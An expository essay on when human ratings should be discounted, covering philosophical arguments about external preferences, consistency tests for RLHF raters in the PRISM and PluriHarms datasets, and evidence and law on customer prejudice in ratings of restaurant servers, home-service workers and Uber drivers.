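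For example, a group of ten people has one free place on a training course, and two of them, Amina and Ben, are candidates. The place is worth 5 units to Amina and 3 to Ben, and does not affect the lives of the other eight. On personal preferences alone, Amina wins by 5 to 3. But six of the eight look down on Amina's community and want Ben to have the place, while the other two want Amina to have it. If each of these wishes counts for 1 unit, Ben wins by 9 to 7. His wish for the place counts once as his own and again through the six people who want him to have it. Amina would benefit more from the place, but she loses it because six people look down on her community.

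Critics answered that Dworkin had it backward. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, called the exclusion undercounting. Ignoring the sincere wishes of six people doesn't look like treating them as equals. Chang agrees that "double counting" begs the question, since an external preference counts once too often only if it shouldn't count at all. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarize his argument, not to make it.

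Dworkin's argument starts from the utilitarian rule that everyone's preferences get equal weight. A Nazi rejects that rule, since he wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian can't consistently be neutral about what the Nazi wants. Chang doubts that this is a contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a political view false and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But that utilitarian would be counting views as a pollster does, and harming some people to carry out theories she thinks are wrong.

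A simpler argument applies to ratings. A platform that asks "How was your ride?" is asking about the service the passenger received. The passenger's opinion about who should have driving jobs doesn't answer that question, so the platform can discard it without settling the dispute between Dworkin and Hart.

Dworkin's test also excludes biased judgments made without malice. Some passengers may give five stars to drivers from their own home town and four to everyone else, without wishing anyone harm. Harsanyi's 1977 list would not exclude these ratings, but other drivers lose work because of them if the platform ranks drivers by rating. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, even kind ones.

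But the test removes too much if taken literally. Dworkin would also exclude personal preferences that come from views about other people, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner would then have a reason to push the ascetic into consuming more. Chang would count a moral view when it shapes what a person wants for herself, and ignore it when she wants to impose it on others. By that rule, a developer should respect a religious user's wish that a chatbot not swear at her, but not her wish that it never swear at anyone. Her thumbs-down on a reply full of swearing could express either wish.

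Dworkin's test fails for a public panel. A panel that decides how a chatbot should treat everyone has to express preferences about other people, and the test would exclude all of those preferences. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested excluding only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. That rule is better for panels, but it has gaps. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, pointed out that someone can believe certain jobs are wrong for women without believing that women matter less, and Baker's rule would not exclude that belief.

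### Filtering judgments or filtering results

Dworkin saw that a vote doesn't show how much of it reflects personal preferences and how much reflects external ones. His remedy was to give people rights, which forbid certain decisions however many votes they receive. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in "Laundering Preferences" (1986), wanted to exclude objectionable preferences before anyone adds them up. In Goodin's terms, rights are output filters and this exclusion is an input filter, the term Chang adopts.

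AI developers can use both output filters and input filters. An output filter might forbid a chatbot to use slurs, whatever score the reward model gives them. An input filter would remove the ratings that rewarded slurs. Goodin noticed that an output filter still lets people's bad preferences influence the choice among the remaining options. For example, a chatbot that can't use slurs can still learn to be politely contemptuous if its raters rewarded contempt.

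To avoid imposing outside values, Goodin looked for grounds for setting preferences aside that people already accept. One is that people's choices sometimes don't reflect what they want. Another is that people sometimes have preferences about their preferences, like a user who enjoys flattery but wishes she didn't. People might also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else did the same. Users, for example, could give up any say over what other people discuss with their chatbots in private. Goodin admits that a secure majority may never need a small minority to return the favor, so only moral principle can explain why the majority would hold back.

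He also argues that sadists unknowingly want society to respect their victims, because humiliating a person is satisfying only if people have a dignity that dogs lack. But a bully may want his victim to be human without wanting anyone to respect her.

### Who has standing to judge

Someone can judge carefully and mean well but still have no right to decide. Chang mentions the right to read a book that others disapprove of. A neighbor may know the book thoroughly and sincerely believe it will make the reader unhappy. Her opinion might be good advice, but on Mill's view the choice belongs to the reader.

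A rater's standing depends on their role. An expert can give evidence about a drug interaction without being invited, but only people selected for a policy panel can vote on it, even if they are badly informed. For a customer rating, a rater has standing if they were the customer.

Checking for one of the three defects can miss the other two. Suppose a driver has 20 ratings. Twelve come from attentive passengers and average 4.5 stars. Two passengers tapped one star to clear the screen. Four gave one star because they think people from the driver's country shouldn't have the job. Two friends who never rode with him gave five stars from borrowed accounts.

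| Ratings removed | Defect | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.50 |
| The two careless ratings | Formation | 3.78 |
| The four hostile ratings | Content | 4.13 |
| The two friends' ratings | Standing | 3.33 |
| All eight | All three | 4.50 |

A check for haste would keep the hostile ratings, since they may not have been rushed. A check that only verified who took the ride would identify the passengers correctly but leave the driver's average further from 4.5 than no check at all. Real cases overlap more than these. By Rawls's standard, for instance, a competent judge tries to allow for her own prejudices, so the hostile passengers may also have formed their judgments badly.

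### Whose values do the excluding

Anyone who writes rules for setting judgments aside could use them to get the answers they want. Rawls anticipates this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he insists that nobody should define a competent judge by her conclusions or principles. He chooses traits, such as knowledge and open-mindedness, that help people find things out in any field and that people of every race, class and group can have. He considers it a mark of ideology to define competence by membership of a group when membership has no known connection with knowledge.

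This is a good but incomplete defense of rules about how people form judgments. Rawls admits that his criteria are vague, and a company could use them to dismiss everyone who dislikes its product as closed-minded. The defense doesn't cover rules about content, which exclude a judgment for what it expresses. Dworkin openly excludes the Nazi's preference for its content, because he thinks that people are equals and the Nazi is wrong. A developer that excludes racist ratings should acknowledge that it is relying on the same moral belief.

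A developer can limit its own discretion by writing the rule before it sees the labels and applying it consistently. If passengers' hostility to one ethnic group disqualifies a rating, so should hostility to any other group, or favoritism. The developer should also check whom the rule removes. If every excluded rater opposed what the developer wanted, it should explain why, although a lopsided result isn't proof of bias. For example, if a false belief about a medicine is more common among people on one side of a question, a fair test of knowledge will remove more people from that side.

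### Refusing a judgment without refusing the person

Harsanyi says that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality." In his formula for social welfare, each person's utility $U_i$ has a weight $a_i$ greater than zero, so everyone counts. Excluding a malicious preference changes only that person's $U_i$, whereas excluding the person would set $a_i$ to zero and discard all his preferences.

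Setting aside a judgment is a separate decision from disqualifying the person who made it. If a passenger marks a driver down for her accent and also reports a broken seat belt, the platform should ignore the first complaint and act on the second. Banning him from rating anyone would lose a safety report, and banning everyone who had ever shown a prejudice might leave few passengers to give ratings. Rawls's procedure also separates the two decisions. It discards a verdict that a competent judge gives in fear but still counts the judge as competent.

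Developers can discard every label from bots and from people who never read the answers, since those labels reflect no judgment. A worker whose supervisor threatens him over every label may also have nothing usable to offer, but that is because of his situation, and his judgment may be excellent once the threat is gone. If a rater doesn't understand medicine, developers should exclude her ratings of drug doses but keep her ratings of whether an explanation was clear.

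Separating good judgments from bad ones requires knowing what each judgment was about, which a star rating or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rarely shows. If a passenger gives a driver a low score because of both the driver's accent and the seat belt, the platform can't remove the accent's effect from the score. It has to either keep the whole rating, including the prejudice, or discard it along with the valid complaint about the seat belt.

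## Checking that the rater has a judgment to give

Before checking whether a rating is prejudiced or coerced, a developer has to check whether the rater made a judgment at all. Most rating forms require an answer, and a rater who has no view or knows nothing about the subject can still give one.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before RLHF. In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions about every two years. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical issue only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, when coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. He concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. If everyone either holds a fixed view or guesses, 13 in 20 means that only 30% hold a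 view, because those 30% repeat their answer and half of the other 70% do so by luck.

Other political scientists argued that most people have stable attitudes and that their answers vary because the questions are worded vaguely. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and found good evidence that surveys contain many hidden non-attitudes, though no sharp line separates having no opinion from having a weak one. When one survey asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% said "don't know" if the interviewer didn't mention that option and 22.4% if the interviewer did. In another survey, a third of respondents around Cincinnati supported or opposed a law that didn't exist.

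People who have no opinion on a question sometimes guess in the same direction, so their guesses don't cancel out when averaged. Smith describes people who supported the Monetary Control Act, an obscure law about bank regulation, because its name sounded like a measure against inflation.

People can also react sincerely but work out their preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one. Slovic attributes this to choosing drawing attention to the odds, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize. By the same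 logic, the same rater could rank answers differently when a developer asks for scores out of 100 than when the developer asks which answer is better.

### Four kinds of response and four tests

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They say the field has put enormous effort into combining preferences and very little into checking whether raters' responses express preferences at all. They sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values, so they would discard it or give it less weight. A constructed preference carries some information but may change with the wording, so they would have the developer ask a better question. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as a rater misreading the scale, which they would fix with a better form or better screening. The fourth kind, a genuine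 preference, is the only one they consider fit to train on as it stands.

A single rating looks the same whichever kind it is. The tests therefore compare several ratings from one person:

- **Repetition:** the rater sees the same item again later. Very different scores suggest a non-attitude.
- **Rewording:** the rater sees the same request in other words. Different scores suggest a constructed preference.
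- **Order:** the two answers swap places. A rater who keeps choosing the one on the left probably isn't reading closely.
- **Related items:** the rater judges several items that involve the same value, such as privacy. Scores with no pattern suggest that she has no settled position on it.

The repetition score for rater $a$ is a simple proportion:

$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{\text{repeated items that } a \text{ rates the same way twice}}{\text{all items that } a \text{ rates twice}}$$

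On a 100-point scale, "the same way" might mean within 15 points. When the rater only picks A or B, random clicking gives a score of about 0.5.

A rater can score low because her preferences are weak, or because she has firm views on a few items and guesses on the rest, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A rater who mildly prefers A and picks it three times out of four will match her own earlier choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), about as often as Converse's respondents did. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference like hers can be reasonable.

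### What the tests found in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, whose creators wanted to record how people's values differ, and PluriHarms, a newer dataset about harmful requests. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people score 150 prompts for harm, on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). They deliberately included many borderline prompts.

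Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often raters contradict themselves. In an appendix to the paper, 55% of a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of those pairs differed in seriousness. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat and the second asks for a more graphic version, so a rater may be right to score them 20 points apart.

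The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The frequency of large gaps varied by subject. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of comparisons for the reactor prompts but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

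In PRISM, the researchers also found 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified each by hand:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
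| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure covers only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so the share of non-attitudes among all ratings could be far lower. The classification also depends on what the researchers found plausible. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine what preference anyone would have about them. Some of these inconsistencies may instead have arisen because PRISM's raters often saw several models' answers together, and the same greeting could look better or worse depending on what was next to it. Either way, a developer would learn little about anyone's values from a score of 10 for "Hi there!"

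### Why filtering is not neutral

Ghafouri and colleagues show that removing inconsistent raters from the training data changes the verdicts as well as reducing the noise. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores were no more alike within a theme than across prompts picked at random.

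The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so removing them makes the panel stricter. The researchers ran simulations that drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, and they report that filtering flipped 18.6% of the verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful.

That percentage may be too high. In the appendix, the verdict flips on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. Together that makes 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine two separate comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flips about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a seemingly routine cleaning step.

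Ghafouri and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that unstable judgments bias the result toward permissiveness. But their measure can also penalize careful raters. Suppose a theme contains one mild prompt and one graphic prompt. A rater who scores both 90 looks more consistent than one who scores them 20 and 90, even though only the second noticed the difference. Comparing each rater's spread with her own usual spread only partly corrects for this. The filter may also remove some people who have a clear view that fewer things are harmful. If a company had asked them to decide on the public's behalf, removing them would discard their votes.

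Nobody has yet shown that the filtered ratings train a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. Developers also can't avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring people with particular traits. Age, education, politics, personality and social media use explained almost none of the inconsistency, even though Li and colleagues found that some of these traits weakly predict how harmful a person thinks a prompt is. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters. Part of that difference may reflect how mixed the prompts in each theme were, but it suggests looking for difficult subjects before looking for bad raters.

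### Knowing enough about this question

A rater can judge consistently and still lack the relevant knowledge. A nurse who misremembers how two medicines interact will probably pick the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question won't reveal her error.

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for contractors who rated answers from Gemini, Google's AI model. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors had previously been supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, contractors were not to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content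 that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. Android Authority found this broadly convincing but doubted that the public would (*Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024). Google gave much the same answer in September 2025, in a Guardian article that Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

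Google has a point about format, which a contractor can judge without knowing the field. But the rule works only if the form has a separate place for each quality and whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes. Even a company that uses ratings only for measurement may rely on them to decide which version to release.

Even when raters know enough, the question may not have a good answer. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons against eight highly ranked reward models. For more than 25% of the labels, at most three of the eight agreed with the human choice. Three people then reexamined 160 of the comparisons and explained their decisions. Unlike the original raters, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad.

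From these explanations the researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels:

1. The original rater made a plain mistake. For example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested board games again.
2. The question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel.
3. People used different criteria. Some preferred a direct answer and others a helpful follow-up question.
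4. People agreed about an answer's faults but not about how serious they were.
5. Both answers gave harmful advice.
6. Both answers were false or irrelevant.

Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected. But only the first cause is clearly the rater's fault. With the last two, even an excellent rater who had to choose would have chosen more or less at random.

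Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight models rejected, removed a group of comparisons in which both answers were often bad, and kept the disagreements about taste and criteria. GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the revised data matched or beat one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 test prompts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether filtering by consistency works, because the method was different and the judge was another language model.

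All this supports judging competence per question rather than per person. A cardiologist may have nothing useful to say about a legal answer. The developer should therefore let raters answer "cannot judge" without penalty, and count how often they do. A rater who uses the option constantly may have the wrong assignments, and an item that every rater marks this way is probably flawed.

### A cheap test and its blind spot

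Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 other items and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents per item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250.

The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to rank everyone else. With 20 repeated choices between two answers, a rater who guesses every time still has about a 6% chance of choosing the same answer both times on 14 or more.

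Developers of research datasets already use versions of this test. For *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave around people, raters saw 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice, and the more consistent raters' answers counted for more. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same answer in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. This is a good reason to keep a record of how strong each preference is.

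Other tasks give much more consistent results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. That margin is generous on a five-point scale, but people may also find it easier to judge how similar two texts are than which one they prefer.

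Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so the developer would see three reliable raters who disagree. The developer might conclude that they have different values and build a separate reward model for each, even though all three might have agreed if the form had asked about information, support and practical advice separately. To find out, the developer has to ask some of the raters what they thought the word meant.

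## Checking for prejudice in customer ratings of workers

Repeating a question exposes raters who guess, but it can't expose prejudice, because prejudice may be consistent. A passenger who takes a star off every driver with a foreign accent will do the same next week. To detect this, a platform has to show that he rates these drivers lower than others for the same service. That is hard because no two drivers give exactly the same service. A gap between two groups' average ratings could come from prejudice, from real differences in service, or from both.

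### Holding the service constant

Experimenters can test for prejudice by controlling the service themselves. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) reviews several such experiments. In one, students took an online course from an instructor they never saw or heard. Half believed the instructor was a man, and half believed the same instructor was a woman. The first group gave higher scores for enthusiasm, fairness and even promptness, which is close to a matter of fact. In another, people read about a bad ride, such as one in a dirty car, and rated the driver lower if they believed the driver was a woman.

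In *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction*, Hekman, Aquino and colleagues (2010) compared employees who read identical scripts. People were still less satisfied with the women and the nonwhite employees than with the white men. Hekman and colleagues blame the kind of judgment companies ask for, which is anonymous, made by untrained raters and usually not based on a set standard. Ratings from a chatbot's thumbs-up button also fit that description, though ratings from a paid annotator with long written instructions don't.

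Not every experiment finds prejudice. In *A Moment for Reflection*, participants received the same overall level of service from servers of different backgrounds, and their ratings showed no evidence of bias for or against any group. The order of the good and bad moments in the service did change the star ratings, but asking people to write a comment before choosing the stars reduced this effect.

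So a platform has to check its own ratings for prejudice rather than assume it is present or absent. Those ratings come from real jobs, where the platform can't have anyone follow a script.

### Servers in 25 restaurants

Masoud Kamalahmadi, Qiuping Yu and Yong-Pin Zhou had unusually good data for checking customer ratings for prejudice, from a large American chain of casual restaurants. Yu describes the work in Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*. Customers paid on a tablet at the table, which then showed a question about how likely they were to recommend the restaurant, from 0 to 10. Managers used the answers to evaluate individual servers, even though the question was about the restaurant.

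The researchers collected 259,281 completed surveys from 25 restaurants in the Pacific Northwest between January and September 2016. They matched these with 1.46 million meal orders, staff records and work schedules. The chain hadn't given them the servers' race or gender, so they inferred both from names, using two programs and checking by hand when the programs disagreed. One program identifies gender correctly more than 95% of the time but ethnicity only about 75%. Such mistakes, if random, would tend to make the measured racial gap too small.

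The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so no group of servers regularly got the difficult customers. The researchers also adjusted for servers' experience, speed and sales skills, for how busy and tired they were likely to be, and for the restaurant, hour, day and week. Only 18% of customers answered the survey, so the researchers applied a standard statistical correction for who chose to respond.

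After all this, minority servers' ratings were 0.6% lower than white servers', and women's were 0.8% lower than men's. White women and minority servers of both sexes were rated 1.0% to 1.3% lower than white men. Women were also two percentage points less likely than men to get a perfect score.

The median server averaged 8.75, so a gap of 1.0% to 1.3% is about a tenth of a point. But most servers had nearly the same average, so losing a tenth of a point moved the median server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and gaining a tenth moved her to the 60th. A manager who gives the best shifts to the highest-rated servers would therefore give noticeably different work to servers whose ratings barely differ.

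The adjustments couldn't account for traits the researchers hadn't measured, such as a server's warmth or how clearly she spoke. If such traits affected the service and differed between groups, they could explain the gap without any prejudice. The researchers ran two further tests to address this possibility.

The researchers compared members of the chain's loyalty program with other customers. If minority servers really were slightly less friendly, the racial gap should be equally large in both groups, because the rotation gave them the same servers. If the gap is smaller among loyalty members, who know the restaurant and its staff better, the explanation has to involve the customers. Brookings reports that the racial gap was closely linked to uncertainty about the service. That fits the theory of statistical discrimination, in which people who know little about an individual rely on stereotypes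 about the group. The gender gap seemed less related to missing information, and Yu attributes it to the lower status people give women in the job.

This test assumes that both kinds of customer would react equally to a real difference in service, but they may not. Regulars who know the menu may not care how well the server explains it, so a real difference in that skill could also produce a smaller ratings gap among regulars.

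The researchers' other test took account of each server's past ratings, which should already reflect warmth, clarity and anything else customers respond to. Men and women with the same past ratings should get about the same new ratings. If the women's are still lower on average, hidden differences in skill are a less likely reason.

This test is too strict in one way, because adjusting for past ratings also adjusts for any prejudice in them. But it may be too lenient in another way. Suppose men's service really deserves 8.8 on average and women's deserves 8.7, and one man and one woman each average 9.2 from only ten surveys. Both have probably been lucky. The best forecast for each is somewhat closer to their group's average, so the woman's forecast is lower even if no customer is prejudiced. With hundreds of surveys per server, luck matters much less.

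Prejudice is still the most likely explanation for a good part of the gap, given the rotation, the two tests and the experiments with scripts. But the tests can't show how much of the 0.6% or 0.8% prejudice accounts for, and a platform would need to know that to subtract the right amount.

### From five stars to thumbs

Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a home services platform that had changed its rating scale overnight. The platform operated in the United States and Canada and used customers' ratings to calculate workers' pay. They published their paper in *Nature* in 2025 and summarize it in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. Their data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

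Under the five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so a four-star rating hurt a worker even if the customer meant it as praise.

Then the platform replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, without telling anyone in advance. White workers now got a thumbs-up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%, and the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. In its list of key findings, Rice Business limits this result to new workers, which would make sense if longer-serving workers were still affected by their old star ratings.

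The lack of an announcement helps the researchers' case, because customers and workers couldn't prepare for the switch or leave beforehand. But its effect on the gap doesn't prove that the gap came from prejudice. Suppose two workers have 100 ratings each:

| | Five stars | Four stars | One star | Average | Thumbs-up, if four or more stars counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 89 | 6 | 5 | 4.74 | 95% |
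| Worker B | 85 | 10 | 5 | 4.70 | 95% |

Worker B may have lost four of his five-star ratings to prejudice, or he may have done slightly worse work on four jobs. Switching to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings hides the difference in either case.

The researchers' preregistered online experiments deal with this problem better, because participants rated identical work by white and non-white workers. They also measured "modern racism", which they define as a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. Participants who held such beliefs were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on a five-star scale, but the beliefs had less effect when participants rated with a thumbs up or down.

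In one version, the researchers kept the five stars but told some participants to consider only whether the performance was good or bad. Participants with stronger modern racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favorably than similar participants who weren't told this. Because the scale hadn't changed, the improvement can't have come from merging four stars with five, which suggests that a clearer question can reduce prejudice in the ratings as well as hide it.

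The researchers studied only male workers, so the result may not hold for women. They also warn that online participants may guess what an experiment is about and behave better than they would as customers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't help much when the prejudice is strong, because a customer who would have given one star out of racial hostility will press thumbs-down.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings also make it harder to tell good workers from excellent ones. The researchers think this matters little when nearly everyone gets five stars anyway. Where a company needs more detail, they suggest replacing the overall score with several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time.

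### When workers respond to biased ratings

Workers respond to the ratings they receive, which can make a biased rating look accurate later. Smit and Santos (2026) show how this can happen in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, using a mathematical model of a platform that recommends workers to users.

The model has 40 workers, half from a dominant group and half from a marginalized one. On each job, a worker chooses high or low effort. Every job pays 1.2 units, and high effort costs the worker 1 unit. The user then rates the job Good or Bad, and the worker keeps that rating until the next job. Users always rate low effort Bad. Fair users rate high effort Good, but a marginalized worker's high effort is rated Bad with probability $\epsilon$. Workers tend to copy others in their group who earn more.

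A worker who makes an effort keeps 0.2 units per job, while one who doesn't keeps 1.2. Effort therefore pays only if a Good rating brings in much more work. Let $g$ be the number of jobs that a worker with a Good rating gets and $d$ the number that a worker with a Bad rating gets. For the dominant group, effort pays when

$$0.2\,g > 1.2\,d, \quad\text{or}\quad g > 6d$$

For the marginalized group with $\epsilon = 0.3$, hard workers have a Good rating only 70% of the time, so effort pays when

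$$0.2\,(0.7g + 0.3d) > 1.2\,d, \quad\text{or}\quad g > 8.1d$$

In Smit and Santos's simulations, when the platform favored well-rated workers only moderately, with a Good rating bringing seven times as much work as a Bad one, members of the dominant group gained by working hard and members of the marginalized group gained by slacking. An auditor who later compared the groups would find that marginalized workers did give worse service, and might conclude that the ratings were fair. For the same reason, the restaurant researchers may have underestimated the harm. If low ratings push a server onto bad shifts, adjusting for shifts leaves out part of the harm that prejudice caused her.

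The platform can get both groups to work hard by showing users more workers with Good ratings. Beyond a certain point, this improves service for users but leaves marginalized workers with less work, because they are more likely to have an undeserved Bad rating. Smit and Santos found that reserving some places on the list for well-rated marginalized workers largely removes this conflict. In one set of simulations with 20 workers on the list, the best number of reserved places rose from 3 to 9 as $\epsilon$ rose from 0.15 to 0.5, with almost no effect on users. When the platform knew only that $\epsilon$ was between 0 and 0.7, reserving places still gave a better worst case than not reserving them.

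The model is much simpler than a real platform. In it, users can't see a worker's group when they choose, which is rarely true in practice, and the platform knows every worker's group, which a real platform may not. Some platforms may also refuse for political reasons to reserve places by group. The model is better evidence that biased ratings can damage workers' effort than of how many places any real platform should reserve.

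A platform shouldn't respond by abolishing ratings. In the model, nobody makes an effort if both the platform and its users ignore ratings. Without ratings, customers would also have little except stereotypes to rely on when choosing a worker. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) gives evidence from a large ridesharing platform where passengers choose their driver. Minority drivers with five or fewer reviews earned 11.6% less than similar majority drivers, while the gap among experienced drivers was 3.3%.

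Drivers who do badly may quit early, which could also narrow the gap. The researchers therefore used a sudden change in demand that affected how quickly drivers collected reviews, and found that extra reviews improved minority drivers' later results. So even if passengers mark minority drivers down a little, their ratings may do those drivers more good than harm. A platform deciding whether to refuse a biased source should compare it with what people would rely on instead.

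### Customer prejudice in American law

Long before star ratings, American courts decided that an employer usually can't justify discrimination by citing its customers' preferences. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American, which hired only women for the job. A trial court ruled for the airline, partly because passengers overwhelmingly preferred women and a psychiatrist had testified that women were better at calming them.

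The appeals court reversed the decision. Judge Tuttle (1971), in *Celio Diaz, Jr. v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.*, wrote that customers' prejudices were largely what "the Act was meant to overcome". The law allows an employer to hire by sex when reasonably necessary to the business, but Tuttle read the exception narrowly. An airline's main function is to carry people safely, and men could do that. Customer preference would count only if the company couldn't perform its main function without satisfying that preference.

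Pan American had an open rule against hiring men, but a ride platform that dismisses every driver rated below 4.6 stars may discriminate by race without any rule about race, if passengers' ratings are prejudiced. In *Discriminating Tastes*, Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) called such ratings a potential back door to employment discrimination. Using Uber as their example, they predicted that drivers would struggle to win a case under Title VII, because the law protects employees and Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors. Uber could also argue that ratings measure how well drivers do their job and that it had no other affordable way to supervise a huge workforce. Only Uber had the data that could show a racial gap.

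They also pointed out that if a platform asks how satisfied a passenger was, and prejudice made him less satisfied, his low rating is an accurate answer, so it is hard to call it an error. But the rating can still be illegitimate, meaning that it shouldn't affect whether the driver keeps her job. Uber already accepted something similar for prices. In some markets, it told drivers that it would ignore ratings from trips with very high surge pricing, when fares rise because demand is high. Those passengers were also sincerely unhappy, but not about anything the driver had done.

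Thomas Liu tested the legal argument in 2020, when he sued Uber on behalf of non-white drivers. Liu, who is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent, had driven for Uber in San Diego until 2015, when the company dismissed him because his average rating had fallen below 4.6. He relied mainly on disparate impact, the rule that an employer may be liable for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. Under this rule, he didn't have to show that Uber intended to discriminate, but he had to allege facts that made a racial gap in dismissals plausible.

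His lawyer emailed a survey to about 20,000 drivers, all the lawyer's own clients, and about a fifth replied. They gave their race and said whether Uber had "deactivated" (dismissed) them because of their star ratings.

| Race given in the survey | Said Uber deactivated them over star ratings |
|---|---|
| White | 17.4% |
| Latinx | 16.9% |
| Black | 24.1% |
| Asian | 24.6% |
| Other | 24.9% |

In *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024), a lawyer surveyed drivers and asked those Uber had deactivated whether low ratings were the reason. An economist found the racial differences in their answers highly statistically significant, but three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the trial judge that the survey couldn't support the claim of discrimination. The survey compared dismissals over ratings with dismissals for other reasons. The judges wanted dismissals over ratings compared with all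 drivers of the same race.

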